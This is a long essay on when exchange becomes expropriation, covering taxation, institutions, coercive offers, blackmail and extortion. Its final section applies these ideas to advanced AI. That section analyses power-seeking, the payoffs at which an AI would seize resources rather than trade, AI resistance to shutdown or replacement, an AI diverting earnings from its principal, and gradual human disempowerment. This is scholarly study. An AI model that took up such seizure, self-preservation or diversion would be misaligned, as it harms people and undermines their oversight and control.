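The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the tax for police. The libertarian already accepts that the police should be paid, and Murphy and Nagel explain why the householder can't claim that he would be richer with no police and no tax. But neither side says how high the tax should be. Almost any tax short of ruin leaves the householder better off than anarchy would, and a gang demanding protection money from a shopkeeper can make the same comparison.

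A tax that funds transfers needs a further argument. Murphy and Nagel remove one objection to it, because the payer can no longer prove robbery by pointing to his gross salary. But a government could use the same reasoning to defend a tax that took from the poor and gave to the rich. Murphy and Nagel therefore had to defend transfers as just, and a reader who rejects their view of justice has no reason to accept the transfers. The libertarian is right that a fee for enforcement does not include money for a third party, but his objection succeeds only if the payer's title was valid to begin with, including against people who own nothing.

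The two taxes also overlap. The police who guard the landowner's house also keep the landless worker out of the landowner's fields. If the landowner and the worker pay the same tax for police, the worker is helping to pay for his own exclusion, which benefits the landowner. A transfer back to the worker might then make the police tax a fair exchange for him. Whether it does depends on how he would have lived if nobody had enforced the landowner's claim, a comparison that Nozick's own proviso requires.

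### Extractive and inclusive institutions

The economist Douglass North looked to the rules that bind a ruler for the difference between protecting and taking. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), he argued that economies need a state to grow and that states are also a main cause of economic decline. A ruler chooses property rules that bring him revenue, which may not be the ones that make the country richest. For example, he may sell one firm the sole right to deal in salt because one seller is easier to tax than a hundred.

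North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England had partly solved this problem after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained enough control over royal finances for lenders to trust the Crown. Olson argued that no faction was strong enough to rule alone, so each accepted a Parliament and independent courts as insurance against the others. In Tilly's history, England's national debt began with the war that followed the revolution, so the rules that protected lenders also helped to pay for fighting abroad.

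Separating property from political power took deliberate effort. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* follows the historian Rafe Blaufarb's account of France before 1789, where lords held courts over their tenants and a man could buy a public office, pledge it for a loan or include it in a dowry. It makes little sense to ask whether a lord in such a country collected money as an owner or as a ruler. The revolutionaries tried to separate the two roles when they abolished feudalism in August 1789.

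Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson extended the distinction to whole societies in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Inclusive economic institutions, in their terms, give most people secure property, treat them equally before the law and let newcomers enter a trade. Extractive institutions take income from one part of society to benefit another. They think inclusive economies last only where power is widely shared and the state is strong enough to keep order. The two won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson for their work on institutions.

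The definition of extractive institutions comes close to Oppenheimer's political means, but the best-known evidence measures only the risk of expropriation by the government. In a 2001 article, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used ratings from zero to ten of how safe foreign investors were from that risk. Because rich countries may find it easier to afford good institutions, the researchers looked for an older cause of institutional differences. They used death rates among early European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies. They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive and built institutions to protect themselves there, while elsewhere they set up colonies to extract wealth. The places with high death rates had less secure property in the late twentieth century and were much poorer.

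These ratings take existing holdings as given. If the twelve landlords of Ruritania felt safe from their government, the country would score well regardless of the people who lost their land. A government that returned the land would lower the score. The ratings therefore measure how secure owners are, which may matter a great deal for investment, but they cannot show whether the owners' wealth came from production or expropriation.

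Edward Glaeser and three colleagues objected in 2004 that such ratings record what rulers do, not the rules that bind them. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone scores well even if no rule stops him from seizing their property. They also suggested that European settlers may have made colonies richer by bringing education rather than institutions. David Albouy argued in 2012 that the death rates were unreliable, because the rates for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that their result held after reasonable corrections. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but studies that do not use these data also support the broader claim.

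China is a harder case for the theory because it has grown much richer since 1978 under a single party that tolerates no rival. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that extractive institutions can produce growth for a time, especially when a country is catching up, but not forever. Unless they say how long such growth can last, no number of years of growth will count as evidence against the theory. Similarly, if we call a country's institutions extractive because the country is poor, we can't then use those institutions to explain its poverty.

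Oppenheimer's distinction therefore still applies to whole systems as a matter of degree, but it no longer sorts individual transactions. Bakers in an extractive country may earn their living honestly, while an inclusive country may have a tariff that enriches a few weavers. Inclusive countries also tax heavily and pay large transfers, and even they don't fully separate wealth from power. Claassen cites the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who argues that the very rich in democracies no longer need armies to defend their property because the state does it for them. Claassen himself thinks that lobbying lets owners turn money back into political power.

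In colonial Peru, the government and large landowners competed to take labour from peasants. From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish government forced districts near the mines of Potosí and Huancavelica to send a seventh of their adult men to work there. In a 2010 article, the economist Melissa Dell compared places just inside and just outside the boundary of this system, and found that households inside it still consumed about a quarter less. She attributes this partly to the government having kept large landowners out of the forced-labour districts because it did not want to compete with them for workers. Outside the boundary, landowners had secure titles and enough influence to get roads built. Oppenheimer would have expected the districts with large estates to be the poorer ones. But Dell compared estates with forced labour in the mines, so her results do not show how the same peasants would have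 done with secure farms of their own.

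## Bargains under pressure, from 1969: when an exchange is also a taking

Comparing whole countries does not tell us how to judge one bargain between a landowner and a labourer with nowhere else to work. The labourer agrees to his wage, and a shopkeeper who pays a gang also agrees, in a sense. Since 1969 philosophers have tried to explain how the two agreements differ, and most have started from the distinction between a threat and an offer.

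### Threats, offers and two baselines

Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the debate. Roughly, in his account, one person coerces another when he says he will do something unwelcome if the other acts in a certain way, and the other believes him and refrains partly for that reason. A threat therefore has to work to count as coercion. A highwayman who shoots a man for defying him has used violence but has not coerced him.

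Threats and offers can be worded the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. A proposal is a threat if it would make the hearer worse off than a baseline, and an offer if it would make him better off.

Nozick describes a slave owner who proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a task. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on which of two reasonable baselines we use. It is an offer compared with what normally happens, and a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

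Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two baselines the hearer prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so he faces a threat. In a second example, a dealer who usually sells an addict his dose for twenty dollars demands that the addict also do an unpleasant job. Morality may require the dealer to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and the new demand is a threat compared with that.

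These answers are plausible, but the rule behind them is odd. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ, and proposed that they should always decide. The Encyclopedia objects that an electricity company would then be threatening all its customers, since they would all prefer free electricity.

Nozick's rule doesn't settle the landless worker's case either. The worker would no doubt prefer a baseline in which he has a field. But the rule lets him choose only between what normally happens and what ought to happen, so to apply it we must already know whether he ought to have a field.

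### One bargain with three threat points

Suppose an owner and a worker can grow 100 sacks of grain together. If they fail to agree, the owner can grow 20 alone and the worker can grow 40 on his own plot. These amounts are their threat points. Together they grow 40 more sacks than they would apart, and if they split that gain equally, the worker gets 60 sacks and the owner 40.

Suppose the land is now closed, so the worker has nothing if the talks fail. Suppose the owner then also threatens to have him beaten if he refuses, an injury as bad as losing 20 sacks.

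| Situation | Owner's threat point | Worker's threat point | Gain from agreeing | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker has land | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Land is closed | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Land is closed and owner threatens a beating | 20 | −20 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

If W and O are the threat points of the worker and the owner, the worker's wage is

50 + (W − O) / 2

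Each sack he loses from his threat point lowers his wages by half a sack, whether the cause is the closing of the land, a thug's threat or a flood. He loses 20 sacks to the closing of the land and another 10 to the threat.

The column for the gain from agreeing is misleading because it makes the bargain appear to create more as the worker's alternative gets worse. The gain rises from 40 to 100 although the harvest never changes. In the last row, only 40 of the 100 come from working together. The other 60 are the plot's 40 sacks, which the worker no longer has, and the beating he avoids.

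A threat helps the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If the owner would lose six sacks by carrying out the beating, his threat point falls to 14 and the worker gets 33 instead of 30. The owner still does better than he would with no threat. Because they reach an agreement, the beating never happens, and a visitor would see only a man working for his pay.

We need a baseline to distinguish the peaceful employer's proposal from the violent employer's. A landless man without a job normally has nothing, and refusing the peaceful employer leaves him with nothing, so the wage of 40 is an offer. Refusing the violent employer leaves him at minus 20, although accepting gives him 30. Philosophers call this mixture of threat and offer a "throffer", and the Encyclopedia's analysis counts it as a threat. But if the baseline is the plot he used to have, the peaceful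 employer's proposal is also a threat, because refusing leaves him 40 sacks short, and accepting only gives him what he could once grow alone.

### Two factories on an island

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tried to determine whether a wage offer can be coercive without first deciding who has a right to what. He thought that socialists and defenders of the market were arguing about freedom when they disagreed over wages. If "coercion" meant a violation of rights, they would have to settle the question of justice before they could decide whether a wage was coercive, and by then the answer would no longer matter to them.

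Zimmerman kept what normally happens as the baseline and granted that most wage proposals are genuine offers. He argued that an offer can still be coercive if the worker would strongly prefer a feasible alternative starting position and the person making the offer is preventing the worker from reaching it.

Zimmerman illustrated this with an island that has two factories, both with bad jobs. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him work. The other owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, gets there first with the same offer. Zimmerman thought that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be partly a dispute about words, since one could say that the kidnapping coerced the man and the job offer merely took advantage of it. Both owners offer the same wage, so we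 cannot tell from the terms of a bargain which kind of employer the man has met.

Zimmerman did not require the employer to have created the worker's predicament. A slave owner who did not do the original enslaving still makes coercive offers if he stops the slave from freeing himself. By the same reasoning, a landowner who honestly bought his farm last year is preventing a labourer from farming today if he has the sheriff remove him from an idle field, even though the landowner, like the second factory owner, never drove anyone out. Rothbard's theory would clear this buyer if the earlier owners had good titles, while Zimmerman's might not.

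Competition complicates this, because if a hundred landowners all offer the same wage, removing one still leaves the worker with ninety-nine identical offers. His position changes only if all of them are removed. Zimmerman accepted that in a competitive market a wage could be coercive only by the second comparison. He added that employers mostly act together when they prevent alternatives, for instance by breaking unions or lobbying for laws that weaken them, but he did not say how much coordination this takes.

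Zimmerman also states his comparison in two ways that can conflict. In his conclusion, he requires the alternative to be better than the worker's position before the offer, but earlier he requires it to be better than the terms of the offer. The worker on closed land has nothing before the offer and gets 40 sacks if he accepts it. His old plot would also yield 40, which is better than nothing but no better than the wage, so the offer is coercive by the wording in the conclusion but not by the earlier wording.

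The wording affects how he reads history. He thought the first factory workers had been better off in their villages before enclosure, and that their wages were coercive if those villages were still viable and capitalists kept them from returning. Later, productivity rose so much that some workers earned more than village life could have given them. He concluded that their wages were no longer coercive by that comparison, although nobody had reopened the commons.

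If machinery raises the joint harvest to 200 sacks, the landless worker's wage rises to 90, more than twice what the plot would yield. A worker who still had his plot would get 110. Because of the closure, the landless worker still gets 20 sacks less, as he did before the machinery, even though he is now better off than his grandfather.

An editor gave Zimmerman a pair of cases that raise the question of title again. In the first, a man who cannot earn a living without a car buys one, and years later somebody steals it and offers to return it if he performs a disagreeable task. In the second, the man had stolen the car, and the person he stole it from takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases, someone takes the car and sets a condition for its return. Zimmerman called the first offer coercive and was unsure about the second. He was willing to accept his theory even where it conflicted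 with a few intuitions, but most people would want to know who owned the car before deciding whether the offer was coercive.

### Wertheimer's test and the question of power

Alan Wertheimer made that question part of the definition of coercion in *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work on the subject. Under his two-part test, the proposal must threaten to make the recipient worse off than he ought to be, usually by violating his rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether he has a reasonable choice is also a moral judgement, since fear of a beating may excuse someone for signing a contract but not for committing a murder.

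The landless worker's situation meets the second part of Wertheimer's test if his alternative is hunger. Whether it meets the first part depends on whether he has a right to land, or at least to a living. Oppenheimer, who blamed the large estates for landlessness, could say that he does. Rothbard could say that it depends on who first ploughed the fields. They could both accept the test and still disagree about whether any given wage in the valley was coerced.

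A judge can still use the test where the law already defines what people owe each other, and Wertheimer developed it from American cases on contracts, plea bargains and blackmail. But it cannot show whether the legal rights themselves rest on a taking. It also handles justified coercion poorly. A policeman who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot seems to coerce him, though the policeman violates nobody's rights.

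Joan McGregor looked at bargaining power rather than baselines. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker depends on him, he can influence whether something seriously bad happens to the weaker, and he takes advantage of this. A labourer facing the only landowner in the valley would count as coerced whatever the history of the land, and would also score high on Zwolinski's scale of coercion. But her test could also condemn an employer who found the labourer starving after a flood and drove a hard bargain. That may be the right moral verdict, but the test does not distinguish an employer who finds a man without land from one who took the land from him.

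### Blackmail and unproductive exchange

Blackmail is difficult for any theory that depends on finding a violation of rights, because the blackmailer usually threatens something he may lawfully do. A man threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret to his victim's friends unless the victim pays him $10,000. He is free to gossip and to accept money. Nozick nevertheless wanted to forbid the sale of his silence, and argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that such an exchange is unproductive.

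Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, reconstructs the argument as two conditions that an unproductive exchange must both meet. First, the buyer would be no worse off if the seller did not exist or had nothing to do with him. Rothbard called this the "drop-dead" condition. Second, the buyer gets relief only from something that would not threaten him if nobody could sell such relief. If everyone knew that selling silence was impossible, a blackmailer who cares only about money would have no reason to talk, and the victim would keep his secret without paying the $10,000.

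Nozick noticed a problem with the first condition. If this blackmailer had not found the secret, a greedier one might have, and in that case the victim is better off because the actual blackmailer exists. Wysocki answers that we should imagine the blackmailer gone and everything else unchanged, with no rival to take his place. This gives the intuitive result, but he concedes that choosing the baseline is an old, unsolved problem.

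The second condition depends on what the blackmailer wants. A malicious gossip who would enjoy telling the secret, or someone who could sell the story to a newspaper, gives something up by keeping quiet, so his silence is a real service. A blackmailer who wants only to be paid for his silence may give up nothing, and so have no service to sell. Nozick accepted that a writer who comes across a secret while researching a book does provide a service by leaving it out. The writer may charge for this, but only as much as he expects to lose in royalties.

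Wysocki objects that a libertarian should not forbid an exchange just because it is unproductive. If neither party violates the other's rights, he would prohibit only fraud, and whether a blackmailer commits fraud depends on his intentions when he makes the proposal. This position is more consistent with Rothbard's principles than Nozick's ban is. Those principles require a seller to contribute very little, since a man can live entirely by charging people to keep their secrets and still be engaging in voluntary exchange.

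Stephen White offers another explanation of what is wrong with blackmail. A conditional threat makes the victim responsible for whether the blackmailer carries it out, and the victim often should not have to bear that responsibility. This explanation fits the case of someone who threatens to harm himself unless his partner stays. It helps less with wages, because we would have to know whether the worker or the landowner should bear responsibility for the worker's hunger.

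### Can payoffs alone define extortion?

Decision theorists, who study how rational agents should choose, want a definition of extortion for a practical reason. Always giving in to extortion invites more of it, but a person who refuses every conditional proposal cannot trade. With a definition based only on each party's preferences, people could identify which proposals to refuse without settling who owns what.

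In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000. Their threat points, which are what they would have without an agreement, are $9,500 for Alice and nothing for Bob, so an agreement appears to gain them $10,500. If they split that gain equally, as the owner and worker did, Bob would pay her $4,750. But the bargain produces nothing, since they have $20,000 between them before and after it. Alice profits only if Bob believes she would spend $500 to hurt him after he refused.

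Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, proposes defining extortion by comparing the possible outcomes with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. A threat is genuine if the threatener likes the victim's surrender best, the victim likes it less than the default, and carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than backing down or never having threatened. It is extortion if carrying it out would also leave the victim worse off than the default. Armstrong doesn't treat the label as a moral verdict, and notes that many boycotts of the American civil rights movement might count as extortion, depending on the default.

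The definition works well for the threatened beating. The default here is the wage of 40 on closed land. Surrender gives the worker 30 and the owner 70. If the worker resists and the owner has him beaten, both do worse than under the default, so the owner is an extorter.

The landless worker's ordinary wage can count as trade or as extortion, depending on the default it is compared with. If the default is that he has neither land nor a job, he starts with nothing and the owner with 20 sacks. A wage of 40 makes both better off, so it is trade. Suppose the default is instead the bargain they would strike if he still had his plot, with 60 sacks for him and 40 for the owner. The owner threatens to close the land unless the worker accepts 40. If the worker accepts, the owner gets the best outcome available, but the worker is worse off than under the default. If he refuses and the owner closes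 the land, the worker gets nothing and the owner 20, so both are worse off than under the default. The same wage of 40 sacks then meets every condition for extortion.

Armstrong recognises that the parties can disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. When a firm in a declining industry wants to cut pay, the union's default is the customary wage and management's is a profitable company. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes two superpowers that have no clear default and can neither leave nor ignore their contest, and concludes that extortion and brinkmanship are then essentially the same.

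Armstrong thinks that norms often supply the default, and that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can plan around it. Hume defended the rules of property in much the same way. This argument gives two neighbours a good reason to accept an imperfect boundary between their fields, but it is weaker for someone who has nothing on his side.

Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested asking instead whether the target would gain from being known never to accept proposals of this kind. A shopkeeper would gain from a reputation for never paying gangs, since burning his shop would bring them no money, but a baker's customer known never to buy bread would only go hungry. This test comes close to Nozick's second condition for unproductive exchange, and it separates protection money from ordinary trade without mentioning rights.

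But the test gives the wrong answer for Nozick's slave. His owner beats him every morning for no reason, so a slave known never to bargain would still be beaten, and the test classes the owner's proposal as trade. The test also favours people who like doing harm. An arsonist who would enjoy burning the shop gives up that pleasure when he takes the shopkeeper's money, so his deal counts as trade too. A greedy gang would therefore have a reason to acquire the same taste.

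For the landless worker, the result of the test depends on how many people refuse and why the land is closed. If one labourer is known never to work for wages, the landowner hires someone else and the labourer starves, so the wage looks like trade. If no labourer would work for wages, an owner who closed his fields to obtain cheap labour, as Oppenheimer believed owners did, would have no reason to keep them closed. The workers would gain by refusing, so the same wage would count as extortion. But if the owner wants the fields for his deer, he will keep them closed whatever the workers do, and his wage offer again counts as trade.

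## Would an advanced AI trade or take? Arguments from 2008 to 2026

Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that machines will one day be able to do without human work and have other uses for the land. People would then have little to bargain with, like labourers whose landowner wants his fields for deer. Others think that even very capable machines would do better by trading with us.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

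Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His list includes self-protection, guarding goals against modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal because a system can turn them into more hardware, backups and protection.

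In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same means. In his best-known example, a machine whose job is to make paperclips deceives people and amasses resources until it has turned as much matter as it can into paperclips. Writers on AI risk call such behaviour power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they serve many goals.

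*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later version of the argument, predicts that a system will want to take what others own, whether "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". It thus groups Oppenheimer's economic and political means together as ways of "taking". This is consistent with the reasoning, which starts from the usefulness of resources and does not depend on how a system gets them. For the same reason, the argument alone predicts that a system will accumulate resources, as a couple saving for a house does, but not that it will steal them.

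The mathematical version of the argument has the same gap. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues, defines an agent's power, roughly, as how well it could do on average across many possible goals if it pursued each one perfectly. Suppose an agent can enter only one room, and its goal gives each room a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a key to one room, it can expect a value of 1/2. With keys to two rooms, it can choose the better one and expect 2/3, and with keys to three, 3/4. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep more options open.

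A third key raises the agent's power from 2/3 to 3/4 whether the agent bought or stole it. If guards lock the agent up for stealing the key, its power falls, so the measure reflects punishment. But the measure depends only on what the agent can reach from its current state, not on who owned the key.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. He called power-seeking misaligned when a system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. One threshold in his argument is that such power-seeking causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the last is that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.

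Carlsmith's category of misaligned power-seeking includes some production and excludes some expropriation. If a company builds a system to swindle pensioners and it succeeds, the system has expropriated them, but it has done what its designers intended. If a system built to answer questions secretly takes translation jobs at a fair price and rents servers with the money, its customers have no complaint, but it is engaged in misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith's test is whether the people in charge meant the system to have the power, and his thresholds are based on how much everyone else loses.

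### When seizure pays

Whether an AI would take what it could buy depends on what each course would bring. Suppose it gains 30 for certain by trading with people. If it tries to seize what they have, it gains 100 with probability p, and otherwise it loses 50 because they defeat it. Seizure pays more on average when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 30

which is true when p is above about 0.53. This assumes that the AI captures everything intact. If the fighting ruins factories and kills the people who know how to run them, a successful seizure might yield only 60, and p would have to be above about 0.73.

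Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. Such a system is less likely to win and has less reason to fight. If nobody can make AI reliably safe, he suggested, people might build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, or credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as rewarding as successful aggression. In the example, an AI that has little use for anything beyond its first 30 might value the whole prize at only 40. It would then need about a 0.89 probability of success before seizure became the better choice.

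The AI's prospects if it stays peaceful matter as much as its chance of winning. The next table uses the original prize of 100 and loss of 50.

| If the AI does not try to seize anything | Value to the AI | Seizure pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner replaces it, which is as bad as defeat | −50 | 0 |
| People leave it alone but will not trade | 0 | 0.33 |
| It trades once and keeps the proceeds | 30 | 0.53 |
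| It trades three times and keeps the proceeds | 90 | 0.93 |

An AI that expects its owner to replace it has nothing to lose by attacking, so even a tiny chance of success is reason enough to try, whereas one that expects a long series of profitable trades needs to be almost certain of winning. The chance of winning may also change over time. A system that trades honestly when its chance is 0.4 may have the same goals as one that attacks when its chance is 0.9, so good behaviour while a system is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger.

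Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, made the argument in a more general form. They divide a universe into regions and give an agent resources that determine what it can do in each. Some actions bring in at least as many resources as they use up. Building solar panels, for example, uses energy that the panels later replace. They prove that if an agent does not care what happens in a region, can obtain resources there without a lasting loss of resources, and would benefit from those resources elsewhere, then every best plan for that agent involves drawing resources from the region.

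They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere to gain a unit of energy, then spend that energy turning a zero into a one. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns as many bits there as it can into ones and burns the rest. In either case, anyone living in the region who liked the original arrangement of the bits loses it.

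A superintelligent machine could mine the earth as well as the asteroids, so it would leave the earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. The greater amount of energy in space is therefore no reason for the machine to spare us, although some people think it is.

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because they gain from trade and cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only while trade brings in more than force or other means would. They grant that Waser may be right about machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their formal model settles little about real contests, because nobody in it guards a region, sets a price or strikes back unless the modeller writes those responses into the rules beforehand. They also say that an agent "seizes" resources whenever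 its actions increase its stock of them, a definition that includes buying them. The theorems support the view that capable agents will want what we have, but estimating how likely they are to take it, and what resources that would use, requires other evidence.

### Contracts for machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way to make trade the better option. They consider AI systems that can plan, have goals at odds with ours, and are strong enough to have some chance against humanity but not strong enough to fight without losses. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. A company will want to replace a system whose goals only partly match its own, just as it replaces faulty software, and the system can expect the police to side with the company.

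They describe the result as a game. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. An "attack" by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it, so an owner can start the conflict by managing his property as the law allows.

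Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would work. Suppose people agree to treat AIs better but still make them work. The AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting back, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Together these require more than 4,000, so no bargain of this kind can work if one-sided exploitation produces only 3,999.

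Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights because otherwise anyone could take what it had earned. It would also need the right to sue for harm, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you resembles a threat. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their affairs private, because each could make them more dangerous.

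No court could enforce a treaty between humans and AIs, because a successful attack might leave nobody to bring a suit. But courts can enforce a series of smaller contracts, each for a single vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, which is more than the 5,000 a successful attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But more trades are enough only if the discount is small. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a year would therefore prefer peace only if it discounted gains by less than 0.06% a year, while one that traded a thousand times a year could discount them by about 45%. The proposal therefore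 depends on frequent trade.

The game also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter how long it traded first. A real attacker could keep its earlier profits and seize the other side's too. At every point, both sides therefore have to expect enough future trade to make trading better than attacking, and the amount needed may grow as they get richer.

The evidence that trade brings peace comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The results are encouraging, but the people in these studies needed one another, and neither group could easily destroy the other. Trade can also make resources more valuable to seize, as when higher oil prices led to more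 attacks in Colombia's oil-producing districts.

### What people would have to sell

The proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, at a cost of 500 dollars in lost fees. She is better off paying an accountant 300 dollars, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI with a limited supply of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more.

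Whether an AI would trade or take depends partly on which resource is scarce. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. If energy limits the AI, every person it employs uses up some of its scarcest resource. Salib and Goldstein accept that its incentive would then be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't compare trading with taking. It shows that the lawyer gains more by hiring the accountant than by doing the return herself, but not that she gains more than she would by taking the accountant's office. Nor does it guarantee that the accountant earns enough to live on, since her pay could fall below that level and still leave both of them better off than if they had not traded.

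Another worry is that an AI with property could buy the means to overpower us. Salib and Goldstein reply that such a system would attack anyway if it had no rights, so rights can at worst postpone the conflict. They concede that a postponed conflict might be worse, since by then the AI could have grown too strong to lose. Their reply also assumes that conflict is practically certain without rights. If owners could have controlled the system for another ten years, giving it property might create a new danger.

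Their answer to people who fear granting rights too early raises another problem. They write that if AIs did something terrifying, people would unite to withdraw the rights, and that the moral stakes would be lower because the rights were granted for human safety. But the rights keep the peace only if AIs expect them to last, and an AI that behaved well might still fear losing its property because of what another AI had done. To be credible, the law would have to punish the offender and leave the other AIs' property alone, just when voters would be least inclined to do so.

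A lasting peace might still be unequal. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, they can expect 64 per cent from a war and people only 16. If the two sides still share equally what they save by not fighting, people get 26 per cent instead of 50. Even without a war, people give up the difference to avoid being attacked, much as a shopkeeper pays a gang.

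### Who owns what an AI earns

Asking whether an AI would trade or take assumes that it could own what it bought, which it currently cannot. An AI has no legal rights or duties of its own, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising an AI as a legal person. American rules on electronic transactions let software conclude a contract that no human has reviewed, but the contract binds the person or firm using the software. That person or firm also gets the title to anything the AI buys on their behalf.

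Sometimes the law gives nobody property in what a machine produces. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for British patents on two inventions that he said his machine had made by itself. He claimed them by accession, the rule that gives a farmer his cow's calf. Hume had counted accession among the sources of property. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court rejected the applications, holding that an inventor must be a person and that accession does not extend from a machine to the ideas it produces. In 2025 an American appeals court denied Thaler copyright in a picture because he had named a machine as its only author.

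An AI can still have possession without title. If it alone knows the password to a digital currency account, it can move the money as it pleases, which is all that Hume's definition of possession requires. Like Zwolinski's thief with the purse, it has no title to what it holds, even if it earned the money.

Suppose a firm's AI translates documents for a hundred dollars, a fair price that customers pay willingly. If it passes all the money to the firm, the firm has made an honest sale. If it keeps ten dollars to rent computing time for its own project, the customers have lost nothing, but it has taken ten dollars from the firm. Under current law, then, an AI cannot gain anything for itself by economic means alone, because whatever it keeps from its principal is expropriation, even if it served the customers well.

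Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that company law in some US states might allow a founder to put software in charge of a company and then withdraw, leaving no human members. The company would hold title to its property, and the software would decide how to use it. If that works, AIs could come to control property without legislators having voted to allow it.

The owner's claim to the hundred dollars is also open to question. By Oppenheimer's definitions, the claim depends on whether the machine is a tool like a plough or one of the "others" whose labour the firm takes for nothing. Rothbard would have had to ask whether the machine owns itself. Salib and Goldstein deliberately avoid the issue, since their argument works whether or not an AI can suffer or deserve anything. They would give an AI property for the same reason Hume gave for respecting anyone's property, which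 is that a settled rule is better than a fight. A property right granted for this reason would not establish who deserved what, and would last only as long as both sides found it useful.

### Losing influence by honest trade

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. This challenges the assumption, shared by all the preceding arguments, that seizure is the danger and trade is the alternative. Economies, governments and cultures have served human needs partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI replaces them in these roles, the institutions will have less incentive to serve people. These institutions can also weaken one another, as when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit machines.

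Suppose a town produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of its businesses. A 25 per cent tax on all income raises 25, of which 15 comes from wages. Then the businesses install AI. Output rises to 1,000, and wages fall to 40 because machines can do most jobs more cheaply. The same tax now raises 250, of which only 10 comes from wages, so the workers' contribution to tax revenue has fallen from 60 per cent to 4 per cent. Every sale and dismissal was lawful, and nobody used force or fraud.

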